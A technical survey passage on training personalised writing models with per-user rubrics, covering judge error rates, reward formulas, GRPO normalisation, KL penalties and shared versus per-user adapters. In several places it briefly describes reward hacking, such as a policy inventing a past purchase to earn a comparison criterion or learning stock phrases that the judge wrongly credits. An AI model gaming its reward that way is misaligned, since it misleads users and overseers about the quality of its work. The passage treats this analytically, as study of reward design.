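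A rubric still helps when the judge gives a single overall rating and sets the weight of each criterion itself. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), policies trained with judges that were given a medical rubric scored between 0.250 and 0.279, depending on the judge, compared with 0.220 to 0.254 for judges that rated without one. The gain was largest, at 0.047, for a 7-billion-parameter judge, which went from being the weakest judge to nearly matching larger ones. In PARL's comparison, separate criteria also did better than a holistic rating, though PARL's rubric generator had the advantage of training.

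Bhattarai and colleagues give a statistical reason to keep the verdicts separate. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the error in the total has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. With five equal weights, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 5, so the variance is a fifth of that of a single verdict. Shared errors don't average out. If the judge gives every confident-sounding draft the benefit of the doubt on all five criteria, asking five questions only repeats the mistake.

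### Weights, penalties and hard limits

Equal weighting is also a choice, and changing it can change the ranking. If the comparison with an older product counts double, A and B tie at 0.67, C gets 0.50 and D gets 0.33. If it counts triple, B ranks first with 0.71, ahead of A at 0.57. Triple weight also lowers $M_{\text{eff}}$ from 5 to about 3.8, because more of the score depends on one verdict.

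In prompt-level rubrics, the model that writes the criteria often also assigns their weights. One scheme from *Rubrics as Rewards* uses fixed values: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. It's harder to find weights for one person. At PARL's strictest threshold, the criteria can't be ranked by how often they appear in the person's past writing, because every surviving criterion holds in every text supplied.

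Some criteria describe faults and should lower the score. Mahmoud and colleagues give these negative weights. With $g_k = 1$ if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A draft earns points for having the desired features and for avoiding the faults, and its score is always between 0 and 1. For each fault, the judge must report whether it is present, not whether the draft is good. Mahmoud and colleagues' grading prompt includes worked examples to prevent that confusion.

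The kitchen rubric needs a penalty of this kind because a policy that gains points for comparing the toaster with an older one can gain them by inventing the older toaster. Suppose a sixth criterion, "claims to have owned a product the reviewer never owned", has a weight of −1, and B makes such a claim. The scores become 0.83 for A, 0.67 for C and 0.50 for both B and D. The penalty only works if the judge can see which products the reviewer has owned.

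This formula also pays a draft for doing nothing. A blank page invents no toaster and uses no exclamation marks, so it scores 0.33. Ahmadi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the two sums apart. They take the share of positive points earned, $s$, and subtract a multiple of the share of possible penalties incurred, $\rho$:

$$\hat s = \max(0,\; s - \lambda\rho)$$

With the paper's value of $\lambda = 0.5$, B falls to 0.1, below D, while the other drafts keep their original scores. The blank page falls to 0.2, which it still gets for having no exclamation marks.

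An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to a draft that meets every criterion and 0 to any other. A model can't raise this reward by meeting the easy criteria and ignoring a difficult one, but all four toaster drafts would get 0. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to write peer-review comments, used a compromise. A comment that broke a hard constraint got 0, and any other comment got a weighted score. For the kitchen reviewer, "invents no past purchases" would make a good hard constraint, but the sentence-length rule would not.

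### Why the scores in a group must differ

A draft's advantage is how far its score is above or below the group's average. If all the drafts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, whether the drafts were all excellent or all poor. The four toaster drafts average 0.6, so training reinforces A and discourages D, but B and C score exactly 0.6 and provide no signal.

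Short rubrics make ties common. Five equally weighted yes/no criteria allow only six different scores, so in a group of eight drafts at least two must tie. PARL-A's rubrics for Amazon reviewers had 4.0 valid criteria on average, and four criteria allow only five scores. Ahmadi and colleagues left out questions with fewer than four criteria because short rubrics gave too little information to tell responses apart. A personalised system that applied the same cutoff would exclude many users.

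Some criteria in a rubric often fail to distinguish between drafts. All four toaster drafts avoid exclamation marks, so that criterion adds 0.2 to every score and doesn't change how the drafts compare. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that in medical, science and general rubrics, between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group.

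Unequal weights, scales and probabilities all increase the number of possible scores. Five yes/no criteria with suitable weights can produce 32 different scores. But GRPO usually divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, which can turn trivial differences into large advantages. If eight drafts meet every criterion and the judge's probabilities put their scores between 0.97 and 0.98, the division makes that 0.01 gap as large as a 0.4 gap in another group. A tie would have been better, because these small variations in the judge's probabilities don't reflect the reviewer's taste. Shan and Shao describe a related trade-off in which denser rewards speed up learning but may not capture the quality of the whole text.

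### Variance-aware rewards

Ahmadi and colleagues designed two rewards to keep scores apart within a group, which they call Complexity and Hybrid. Both start from the separate shares of points and penalties. For a rubric with $n$ criteria,

$$r_{\text{complexity}} = 20\, m_n\, \hat s^{\,1.2}, \qquad m_n = 1 + \frac{\log(n+1)}{5\log 26}$$

$$r_{\text{hybrid}} = \max(0,\; 15s - 4.5\rho) + 5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{all positive criteria met, no faults}]$$

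The exponent 1.2 makes the step from good to excellent worth slightly more than the step from poor to fair. The factor $m_n$ gives longer rubrics a bonus, on the view that meeting 17 of 18 criteria is a greater achievement than meeting five of five. Hybrid adds five points for a perfect response. With the original five criteria, the toaster drafts score 17.0, 12.0, 12.0 and 7.4 under Complexity and 12, 9, 9 and 6 under Hybrid, so B and C still tie under both.

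They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on heart-related questions and tested it on 500 others from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics by physicians:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.362 |
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | 0.396 |
| One overall rating from the judge | 0.412 |
| Hybrid | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.502 |

The gains over both older rewards were statistically significant. A clinician who read 56 of the Complexity model's answers found 34 acceptable.

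Ahmadi and colleagues' explanation for the gains is less convincing. They argue that the bonus for long rubrics produces a larger update on hard questions. But all the responses in a group answer the same question under the same rubric, so the bonus multiplies all their rewards by the same number. Their version of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels that number exactly. The factor of 20 cancels too, and unless a response is perfect or has faults, Hybrid gives the same advantages as a plain weighted sum. Partial credit can't explain the difference either, since the weighted sum with fixed weights also gives it. The remaining possible explanations are the exponent, the separate penalty, the bonus for perfection and the switch from fixed category weights to each rubric's own point values. The experiment changed several of these at once, so it supports the combination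 without showing which changes helped.

### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani and colleagues replaced adding up points with Rubric Response Theory (RRT). It borrows from item response theory, which testing agencies use to estimate a student's ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. RRT treats each criterion as an exam question and each draft as a student.

Every draft has an unknown quality $z$. Every criterion has a difficulty $b_j$, the quality at which a draft has an even chance of meeting it, and a discrimination $a_j$, which sets how sharply that chance rises with quality:

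$$P(\text{draft meets criterion } j) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best fits all the draft's verdicts, shrunk slightly towards zero to prevent extreme estimates. A small network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and it continues to train on new verdicts as the policy changes.

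This rough example gives all five kitchen criteria the same discrimination ($a_j = 1$), sets their difficulties from how many of the four drafts met them ($b_j = 1$ minus twice the pass rate), and gives quality a prior variance of 1. The rewards are then about 0.55 for A, 0.07 for B, 0.08 for C and −0.36 for D. The tie between B and C breaks slightly in C's favour because B lacked the short opening that the other three drafts had. If the comparison with an older product had twice the discrimination, B would come out ahead. Unlike a criterion's points, which express how much it should count, its discrimination expresses how much a verdict on it reveals about the rest of the draft.

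A 4-billion-parameter policy earned an average of 70.0% of the available points across four datasets before training, 73.8% after GRPO with summed points and 75.5% with RRT. Two other methods, which adjust the weights according to how much verdicts or scores vary between responses, reached 74.7% and 73.1%. RRT left fewer ties and led to shorter responses. It can also be used to select the criteria worth judging. When only half were judged, the policy still reached 73.9%, and each training step took about a quarter less time.

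Some of the evidence for RRT is weak. Each condition had only one training run, and with two other policies RRT did about as well as added points, with the share of criteria met 0.2 percentage points lower for one policy and 0.1 higher for the other. In simulations, RRT preserved the correct advantages better than simple counting when the judge made errors on particular criteria, but slightly worse when the judge was lenient towards long responses.

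RRT also assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, so that a draft that meets one is more likely to meet the others. That is plausible for the facts in a medical answer but doubtful for a person's writing habits, since there is no reason why drafts without exclamation marks should also contain better comparisons. A criterion that doesn't correlate with the others gets low discrimination and counts for less, and an unusual personal preference may well be such a criterion.

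### How often judges err

All these formulas take the verdicts as given. Mahmoud and colleagues measured judges' error rates by comparing their verdicts with the majority vote of a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The judges graded one small model's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. A false positive is a verdict that credits a criterion the panel rejects, and a false negative is the reverse. Both error rates are percentages of all verdicts, so a judge's agreement rate and two error rates in each field add up to about 100%.

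| Judge | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | False positives: medicine | False positives: science | False negatives: medicine | False negatives: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
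| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Every judge was more likely to give undeserved credit than to withhold deserved credit, and almost all of the weakest judge's errors were cases of undeserved credit.

The panel can be wrong too, so 92% agreement with it does not mean that 92% of the verdicts are right. On a separate set of about 3,200 verdicts per field, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 (macro-F1, out of 100) against human experts. GPT-OSS-120B did as well, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

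A judge that is equally generous to every draft does GRPO little harm, because the group's average rises with the scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), one judge gave an untrained model 54.1 points and another gave the same responses 33.7, yet the two judges ranked eleven models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.84). Generosity that varies between drafts is harmful because it changes which draft wins.

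False positives are especially harmful when a policy is trained to score highly. Suppose eight drafts each truly meet three of the five kitchen criteria, and the judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion one time in ten. The group contains 16 unmet criteria, so the chance of at least one wrong credit is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. Unless a false negative cancels it, the draft with that credit scores higher than equally good drafts, and GRPO reinforces whatever earned the credit, perhaps a vague phrase like "better than most toasters". Such drafts then become more common, so false positives can multiply as training goes on. False negatives also distort the ranking, but training makes the drafts they affect less common.

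Asking the same judge again won't catch most of these errors. When Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 give each verdict three times, single verdicts differed from the consensus only 1.27% of the time on average. A judge can be that consistent and still make the same mistake every time. The reason to use an ensemble is that different judges might not share the mistake.

### Judging a personal style

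Medical and science criteria are mostly about whether a fact is present. The closest evidence on personal style comes from *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which gave judges a sample of an author's writing and two other texts, and asked which of the two was closer to the sample in style. The 636 test cases covered reviews, emails, blogs, news and other writing, and guessing would be right half the time.

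| Judge or measure | Different kinds of writing | Two human authors, same kind of writing | Model text with and without the author's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.961 | 0.807 | 0.678 |
| o4-mini | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.597 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.693 | 0.679 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.689 | 0.608 | 0.525 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.263 | 0.418 |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.869 | 0.700 | 0.631 |

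The last column is the closest to GRPO, in which one model writes several texts for the same task. In that column, the best judge was right about two-thirds of the time, and its lead over simple word overlap was within the margin of error. GRPO's comparisons may be even harder to judge, because all the drafts in a group come from the same policy with the same information about the user.

Some of these figures understate the judges' accuracy. In the last column, the correct answer is the text written by the model that had seen a sample of the author's work, but that model may have failed to imitate the author. Llama scored below chance partly because answers such as "both" or "neither" counted as wrong. When the prompt forced a choice, its average rose from 0.379 to 0.510, which is still about chance.

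People also find style hard to judge. Human annotators agreed on content preferences at a rate of 0.779, on style at 0.641 and on which text would be more useful to edit at 0.400. Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand. People and the model agreed on 90.9% of the verdicts, weighted by importance, and disagreed mostly on softer criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity.

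Jangra and colleagues tested overall impressions of style, not verdicts on written criteria. A good rubric should make the task easier, though how much depends on the criterion. A short program can count the words in the kitchen reviewer's first sentence and check for exclamation marks without error. A judge has to decide whether a flaw is concrete, whether a comparison is real and whether the ending warns the right people. These three criteria are the closest to what the reviewer cares about, and also the ones a judge is most likely to get wrong.

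## Training the policy with GRPO on user-specific rewards

After the judge scores a group of drafts, GRPO uses the scores to update the policy's parameters. It uses only the differences between the scores, so even if all four toaster reviews were poor, GRPO would still reinforce the best one. This suits personal rubrics, because a strict rubric and a lenient one can both separate better drafts from worse ones. Relying on differences also means that a small mistake by the judge can cause a large update in the wrong direction.

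### One update, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a way to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With personal rubrics, an update has five steps:

1. The system chooses a user and a task, such as the kitchen reviewer and a toaster, and builds a prompt from the task and some information about the user.
2. The policy writes a group of $G$ drafts for that prompt. DeepSeekMath's group size was 64, while *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* used groups of eight.
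3. The judge scores each draft on that user's rubric.
4. The system compares each score with the group's average to get the draft's advantage.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make drafts with positive advantages more probable and drafts with negative advantages less probable.

A real update combines many such groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to recommend films, combining 48 requests in each step, with eight lists of titles per request.

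If $R_i$ is the score of draft $o_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token (a word or part of a word) in the draft gets this same advantage. If draft A wins because it names a concrete flaw, training also reinforces its opening, its punctuation and any details it invented.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how well a response should score. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average score of a group of drafts, which saves memory but requires the policy to write several drafts for every prompt.

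The training algorithm then changes the parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,n_i}\Big],\qquad \ell_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

The terms are:

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over users, tasks and sampled groups.
- $n_i$ is the number of tokens in draft $i$, $t$ is a position in it, and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the contribution of the token at that position.
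- $\rho_{i,t}=\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t})$ is the probability the policy now gives to that token, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the draft. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens.
- $\varepsilon$ sets how far this ratio can move before the formula stops rewarding further movement.
- $\beta D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty for that token, with strength $\beta$ as before.

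Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token belongs to a draft with a positive advantage. Once the token is 20% more probable than when the policy wrote it, raising its probability further does not increase the formula's value. For a draft with a negative advantage, the same is true of lowering the token's probability once it is 20% less probable. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the full correction still applies. Clipping matters when the system makes several updates from the same drafts. DeepSeekMath made only one update from each set of drafts, so the ratio was always 1 when the update was computed and clipping had no effect.

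*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that dividing by $n_i$ gives short drafts a larger update per token than long ones. This favours short drafts among the good ones and penalises long drafts less among the bad ones. For example, a bad 400-word toaster review gets half the penalty per token of an equally bad 200-word one. Length is often part of a user's taste, and dividing by $n_i$ changes the length of drafts for reasons unrelated to the rubric.

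### The KL penalty

The formula contains two earlier versions of the policy, which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) warns against confusing. The system keeps refreshing $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the version that sampled the current drafts, while the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays frozen. Clipping limits each round of updates, but many small steps can still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

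DeepSeekMath estimates that distance for each token as

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}-1$$

The estimate is zero when the two models give a word the same probability and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a word a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.4, the estimate is about 0.19. DeepSeekMath set $\beta$ to 0.04, which makes the penalty for that word about 0.008.

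PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). GRPO's advantages are therefore calculated from the rubric scores alone.

Some work on mathematics drops the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that a learned reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, so the policy should stay near them, but a program that checks answers doesn't have this limitation. Here a learned model judges the text, so the case for the penalty still holds.

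If the reference model writes generic prose, the penalty pulls every user's drafts towards that style, most strongly for users whose taste is furthest from it. Starting from a model already fine-tuned on users' texts should reduce this effect.

### What the judge's mistakes do to the advantages

The table shows the advantages for the four toaster drafts, then for the same drafts after the judge wrongly credits D with including a concrete flaw and a comparison. The last two rows are for a different group, in which all four drafts deserve 0.6 and the judge overrates one.

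| Case | Scores | Advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | +0.2, 0, 0, −0.2 |
| D gets two undeserved criteria | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | +0.1, −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 |
| Equal drafts, one overrated by 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.05, −0.05, −0.05, +0.15 |
| Equal drafts, one overrated by 0.02 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.62 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.005, −0.005, −0.005, +0.015 |

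In the second case, GRPO reinforces the worst draft as strongly as the best. It also discourages B and C, although the judge's verdicts on them haven't changed. B compared the toaster with an older one, which the reviewer wants, so the policy becomes less likely to make such comparisons.

In the third case, the overrated draft gets a larger advantage than A earned for being the best of a varied group, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. When the drafts are equally good, the judge's error is the only source of spread, so the size of the error cancels out. A single overrated draft in such a group of $G$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, whether the error is 0.02 or 0.2. That advantage is 1.73 in a group of four and 2.65 in a group of eight. Each draft has less weight in a larger group's average, but the judge also has more chances to err.

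The same cancellation can make it ineffective to give a reward a small weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents trained with a small extra reward whose weight varied over a tenfold range. The advantages reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, with no trend as the weight changed, and training collapsed in every run.

Graded rewards are more exposed to this problem than pass/fail rewards. Li and colleagues show that among groups of eight pass/fail rewards that aren't all equal, the largest standard deviation is at most 1.51 times the smallest. With graded rewards, the ratio can be much larger. In one version of their method, a film earned a reward equal to the share of people who had suggested it, so a film named by one person out of 40 could earn the same advantage as one named by all 40. A run with this reward became unstable after about 850 steps, and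 its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. But a different model trained normally on the same kind of reward with an added control on list length.

### Whether to drop the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes this in a method called Dr. GRPO, which also removes the division by response length. In tests on mathematics, Dr. GRPO preserved accuracy and made wrong answers much shorter. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to express uncertainty and reports that removing only the division by the standard deviation raised its scores by 0.06 on average.

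There is also evidence for keeping the division by each group's standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) cites repeated observations that this division stabilises training and lets a model learn more from the same number of samples. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, it worked better than dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation, even for fractional rewards.

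These tests don't settle the question for personal rubrics, where a judge of style may often be wrong and a trained policy may produce very similar drafts. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples the minimum noise in a normalised update. The case for dropping the division, or for using a batch-wide standard deviation, is therefore stronger for personal rubrics than for mathematics. Neither change would help in the second case in the table, where the judge's errors have changed the ranking.

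### One policy for many users

Users share one policy, which learns from groups of drafts that each belong to a single user. The judge applies one rubric within a group, so differences in difficulty between rubrics largely cancel. If the judge scores four drafts 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 under a gardener's strict rubric, their advantages are the same as those of the toaster drafts.

Users with very hard or very easy rubrics still have less influence on the policy. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with pass/fail rewards in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. If a share $p$ of a user's drafts pass, the average size of an advantage is about $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That is 1.00 for a user whose drafts pass half the time and 0.60 for users whose drafts pass 10% or 90% of the time.

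Dropping the division would make this imbalance worse. The average size would become $2p(1-p)$, or 0.50 for the middle user and 0.18 for the other two, so each of those two users' influence would fall from 60% to 36% of the middle user's. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the division's effect as extra weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ on the easiest and hardest prompts. The division therefore magnifies the judge's small errors, but it also gives users with extreme rubrics more influence than they would have without it.

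If nine out of ten reviewers like exclamation marks, nine out of ten groups may reward them, and the policy may learn to add them for everyone. Sampling by text instead of by user also gives prolific writers more weight. Li and colleagues' film data contain a similar skew. The average test request drew recommendations from 5.35 people, but the average reply belonged to a request that drew them from 17.2. They corrected for this in training by sampling every request equally, and a personalised system could likewise sample users equally.

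### What the policy knows about the user

If the prompt contains only the task, the policy can't distinguish the kitchen reviewer from anyone else and can learn only an average taste. The reward also becomes noisy, because the same draft scores well for one user and badly for another. Li and colleagues measured this in film recommendation, where training had scored each group of lists against one person's suggestions without identifying that person to the model. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages.

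The policy must therefore receive the user's history, the rubric or both during training, and the same kind of information afterwards.

If the prompt contains the user's history but no rubric, the policy must learn which features of the past reviews raise the score. It then needs no rubric generator after training, and it can learn habits that the rubric misses. But the prompt is long, because it must include all forty reviews for every request.

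Putting the rubric in the prompt makes the task closer to following instructions. The policy can serve a new user as soon as a rubric exists, and a user who deletes a criterion should see the effect in the next draft. But because the prompt contains the criteria that the judge will use, the policy can optimise for their literal wording. Any error in the rubric also affects the policy through both the reward and the prompt.

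If the policy receives both the criteria and the user's reviews, it can use the reviews to interpret the criteria. For example, "Names one concrete flaw" is clearer alongside ten examples of the flaws this reviewer notices. A written profile is a compromise that takes less compute. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* describes a system that generates one profile of up to 500 tokens for each user and stores it for later requests.

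### Personalized GRPO

Wang and colleagues, who work at Apple, argue that GRPO discards useful information when it compares drafts only within a group. Their method, Personalized GRPO, compares each score with the past scores of a preference group, meaning a set of users or examples expected to share a taste. If $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards so far for preference group $p$, the advantage is

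$$\tilde A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The system doesn't need to store old scores. It updates a count, a mean and a sum of squared differences after each draft, and it relies on the current batch until it has seen enough scores.

Suppose past drafts for people like the kitchen reviewer averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The toaster drafts then get +1, 0, 0 and −1. In the group of equal drafts, a draft scored 0.2 too high gets +1 instead of +1.73, and one scored 0.02 too high gets only +0.1. This looks like a benefit for rubric rewards, although Wang and colleagues didn't design the method to handle a judge's mistakes.

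The paper makes a weaker argument for Personalized GRPO, which is that it corrects the imbalance between users with pass rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. But if $\mu_p$ is the pass rate and $\sigma_p$ its usual standard deviation, the new formula gives these users the same average absolute advantages as before (0.60, 1.00 and 0.60). Any gain must have another cause, perhaps a steadier baseline or no longer magnifying small reward differences within groups of similar drafts.

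The main experiment used MovieLens, a set of film ratings. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model read a user's age range, gender, occupation and viewing history, then chose the next film from four candidates. Wang and colleagues sorted users into preference groups by age, gender and occupation. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
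|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Personalized GRPO, everyone in one group | 73.0% | 10.1 |
| Personalized GRPO, 10 groups | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| Personalized GRPO, 20 groups | 75.7% | 6.9 |
| Personalized GRPO, 50 groups | 74.1% | 26.9 |
| Personalized GRPO, 10 groups, random membership | 72.0% | 18.4 |

The gain with ten groups was statistically significant (p = 0.009) and almost vanished when group membership was random, so the grouping seems to matter. The size of the gain is less certain, because elsewhere in the paper Wang and colleagues report an improvement of 2.0 points instead of 3.8 on what appears to be the same four-choice test (63.79% for standard GRPO and 65.77% for their method).

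They also trained models to write, using a reward that measured word overlap with a reference text. With the 8-billion-parameter model, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.608 to 0.627 on music reviews by seven invented personas, from 0.608 to 0.614 on Goodreads book reviews, and from 0.434 to 0.465 on descriptions of the next song a listener would play. Two judge models, each given three versions of the instructions, preferred Personalized GRPO's book reviews 67–75% of the time and its song descriptions 50–56% of the time, which is close to a tie. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed.

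None of this tested individual users' rubrics. The Goodreads experiment treated each star rating as a preference group, so all five-star reviews shared one set of statistics no matter who wrote them. Even 50 groups drawn from about 6,000 people widened the gap, which Wang and colleagues attribute to too few samples per group. Giving every user their own statistics, the obvious extension, could make that shortage worse. Wang and colleagues call accounting for differences in preference "essential" in the abstract on Apple's research site, but the evidence better supports their wording in the paper, that it "can be helpful".

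The paper's clipping ratio uses the frozen reference model's probability as its denominator, whereas DeepSeekMath uses the probability under the policy that sampled the drafts. Anyone reproducing the method also has to decide which to use.

### A shared policy or an adapter for each user

The alternative to one policy for everyone is a separate adapter for each user. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights $W$ and adds a small trainable correction:

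$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trains one such adapter on a single person's texts to rewrite AI-edited prose in that person's style. An adapter can store the kitchen reviewer's habits without taking up space in the prompt, and training for other users can't overwrite them.

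Storage for individual adapters grows with the number of users, however. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) examined a design with 4.19 million parameters per user, which would take up 8.60 GB for 1,024 users. The paper's own method, LINEUP, needs about 151 MB because users share a bank of components and each person adds only eight numbers. *User as Engram* (2026) estimates that individual adapters for a million users would take up 14.2 TB, compared with about 100 GB for a partly shared design that stores facts about each user.

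Much of what separate adapters learn is common across users. Sui and colleagues took 32 directions of change from one set of users' adapters, less than 1% of the available dimensions. These directions captured 54–68% of the changes in other people's adapters, compared with 0.78% for random directions. Sharing directions across users, as LINEUP does, didn't reduce quality. On news headlines, ROUGE-1 was 0.186 with no personalisation, 0.198 with past headlines in the prompt, 0.216 with individual adapters and 0.222 with LINEUP.

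Individual adapters also have little data to train on. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Adapts to Any* that parameters trained from scratch on a few of one person's choices will overfit those examples and fail to predict the person's next choice. Their work concerns reward models, but the argument also applies to a policy. With a single past item per user, Sui and colleagues' shared method sorted news articles with 80.6% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for individual adapters.

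GRPO doesn't train the policy to copy the user's texts, so the policy is less likely to memorise them. It would instead overfit to the rubric, which may contain four criteria drawn from ten reviews. A policy trained only for the kitchen reviewer could learn one opening, one complaint and one closing warning that always pass, and use them in every review. A shared policy is trained on thousands of rubrics, so a trick that works on only one of them adds little to its total reward. But if a trick gets undeserved passes from the judge on every rubric, the policy would learn to use it for every user.

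Shared training works least well for unusual users. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a network that reads a user's past texts and produces an adapter in one pass, without further training. Compared with a single adapter shared by all users, this raised ROUGE-1 for more than three-quarters of users in almost every setting on LongLaMP's reviews and Reddit posts. But they expect the network to serve people unlike anyone in the training data poorly, and think only individual fine-tuning would help those people much.

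Cai and colleagues address this by giving more weight in training to users whose preferences are hard to learn. With inferred rubrics, a user's drafts may keep scoring badly because the user has rare tastes, or because the rubric generator wrote a criterion that no good review would meet. Extra weight would help in the first case but make the policy worse in the second.

The comparisons by Sui and colleagues and by Augenstein and colleagues used supervised training, in which a model learns directly from existing texts. Training individual adapters with GRPO would take much more compute, because every update needs new drafts and new verdicts. If one adapter took 200 updates with eight drafts each, and the judge checked five criteria in separate calls, each user would require 1,600 drafts and 8,000 verdicts. For 10,000 users, that is 80 million verdicts. A shared policy can spread the training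 compute over all its users, and someone who joins later needs only a history or a rubric in the prompt. A shared policy is therefore the sensible starting point for most users, with a small individual correction for those it serves badly.

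## What training on user-specific rubrics has achieved so far

Two methods from 2026, PR² and IAP, come closest to inferring a rubric from a user's writing and training a generator on it. Both reward a model for meeting criteria specific to one user, but they use LaMP-QA, so the criteria come from the asker's own explanation of the question rather than from past writing.

*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* gives an example of such criteria. One person asked whether eating bone marrow is forbidden and explained that they wanted to know whether it counts as eating blood, preferably with references to the Tanakh (the Hebrew Bible). The rubric has three items, all about the answer's content rather than its style: a comparison with eating blood, religious rulings, and references to the Tanakh.

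PR² and IAP therefore test whether a policy can learn from user-specific rubrics that are largely correct, rather than from guessed ones. Neither trains a policy on rubrics inferred from past texts. The alternatives don't either, since they use written critiques, a style profile, a learned style score or a teacher model that reads the rubric.

### PR²: searching the user's past questions

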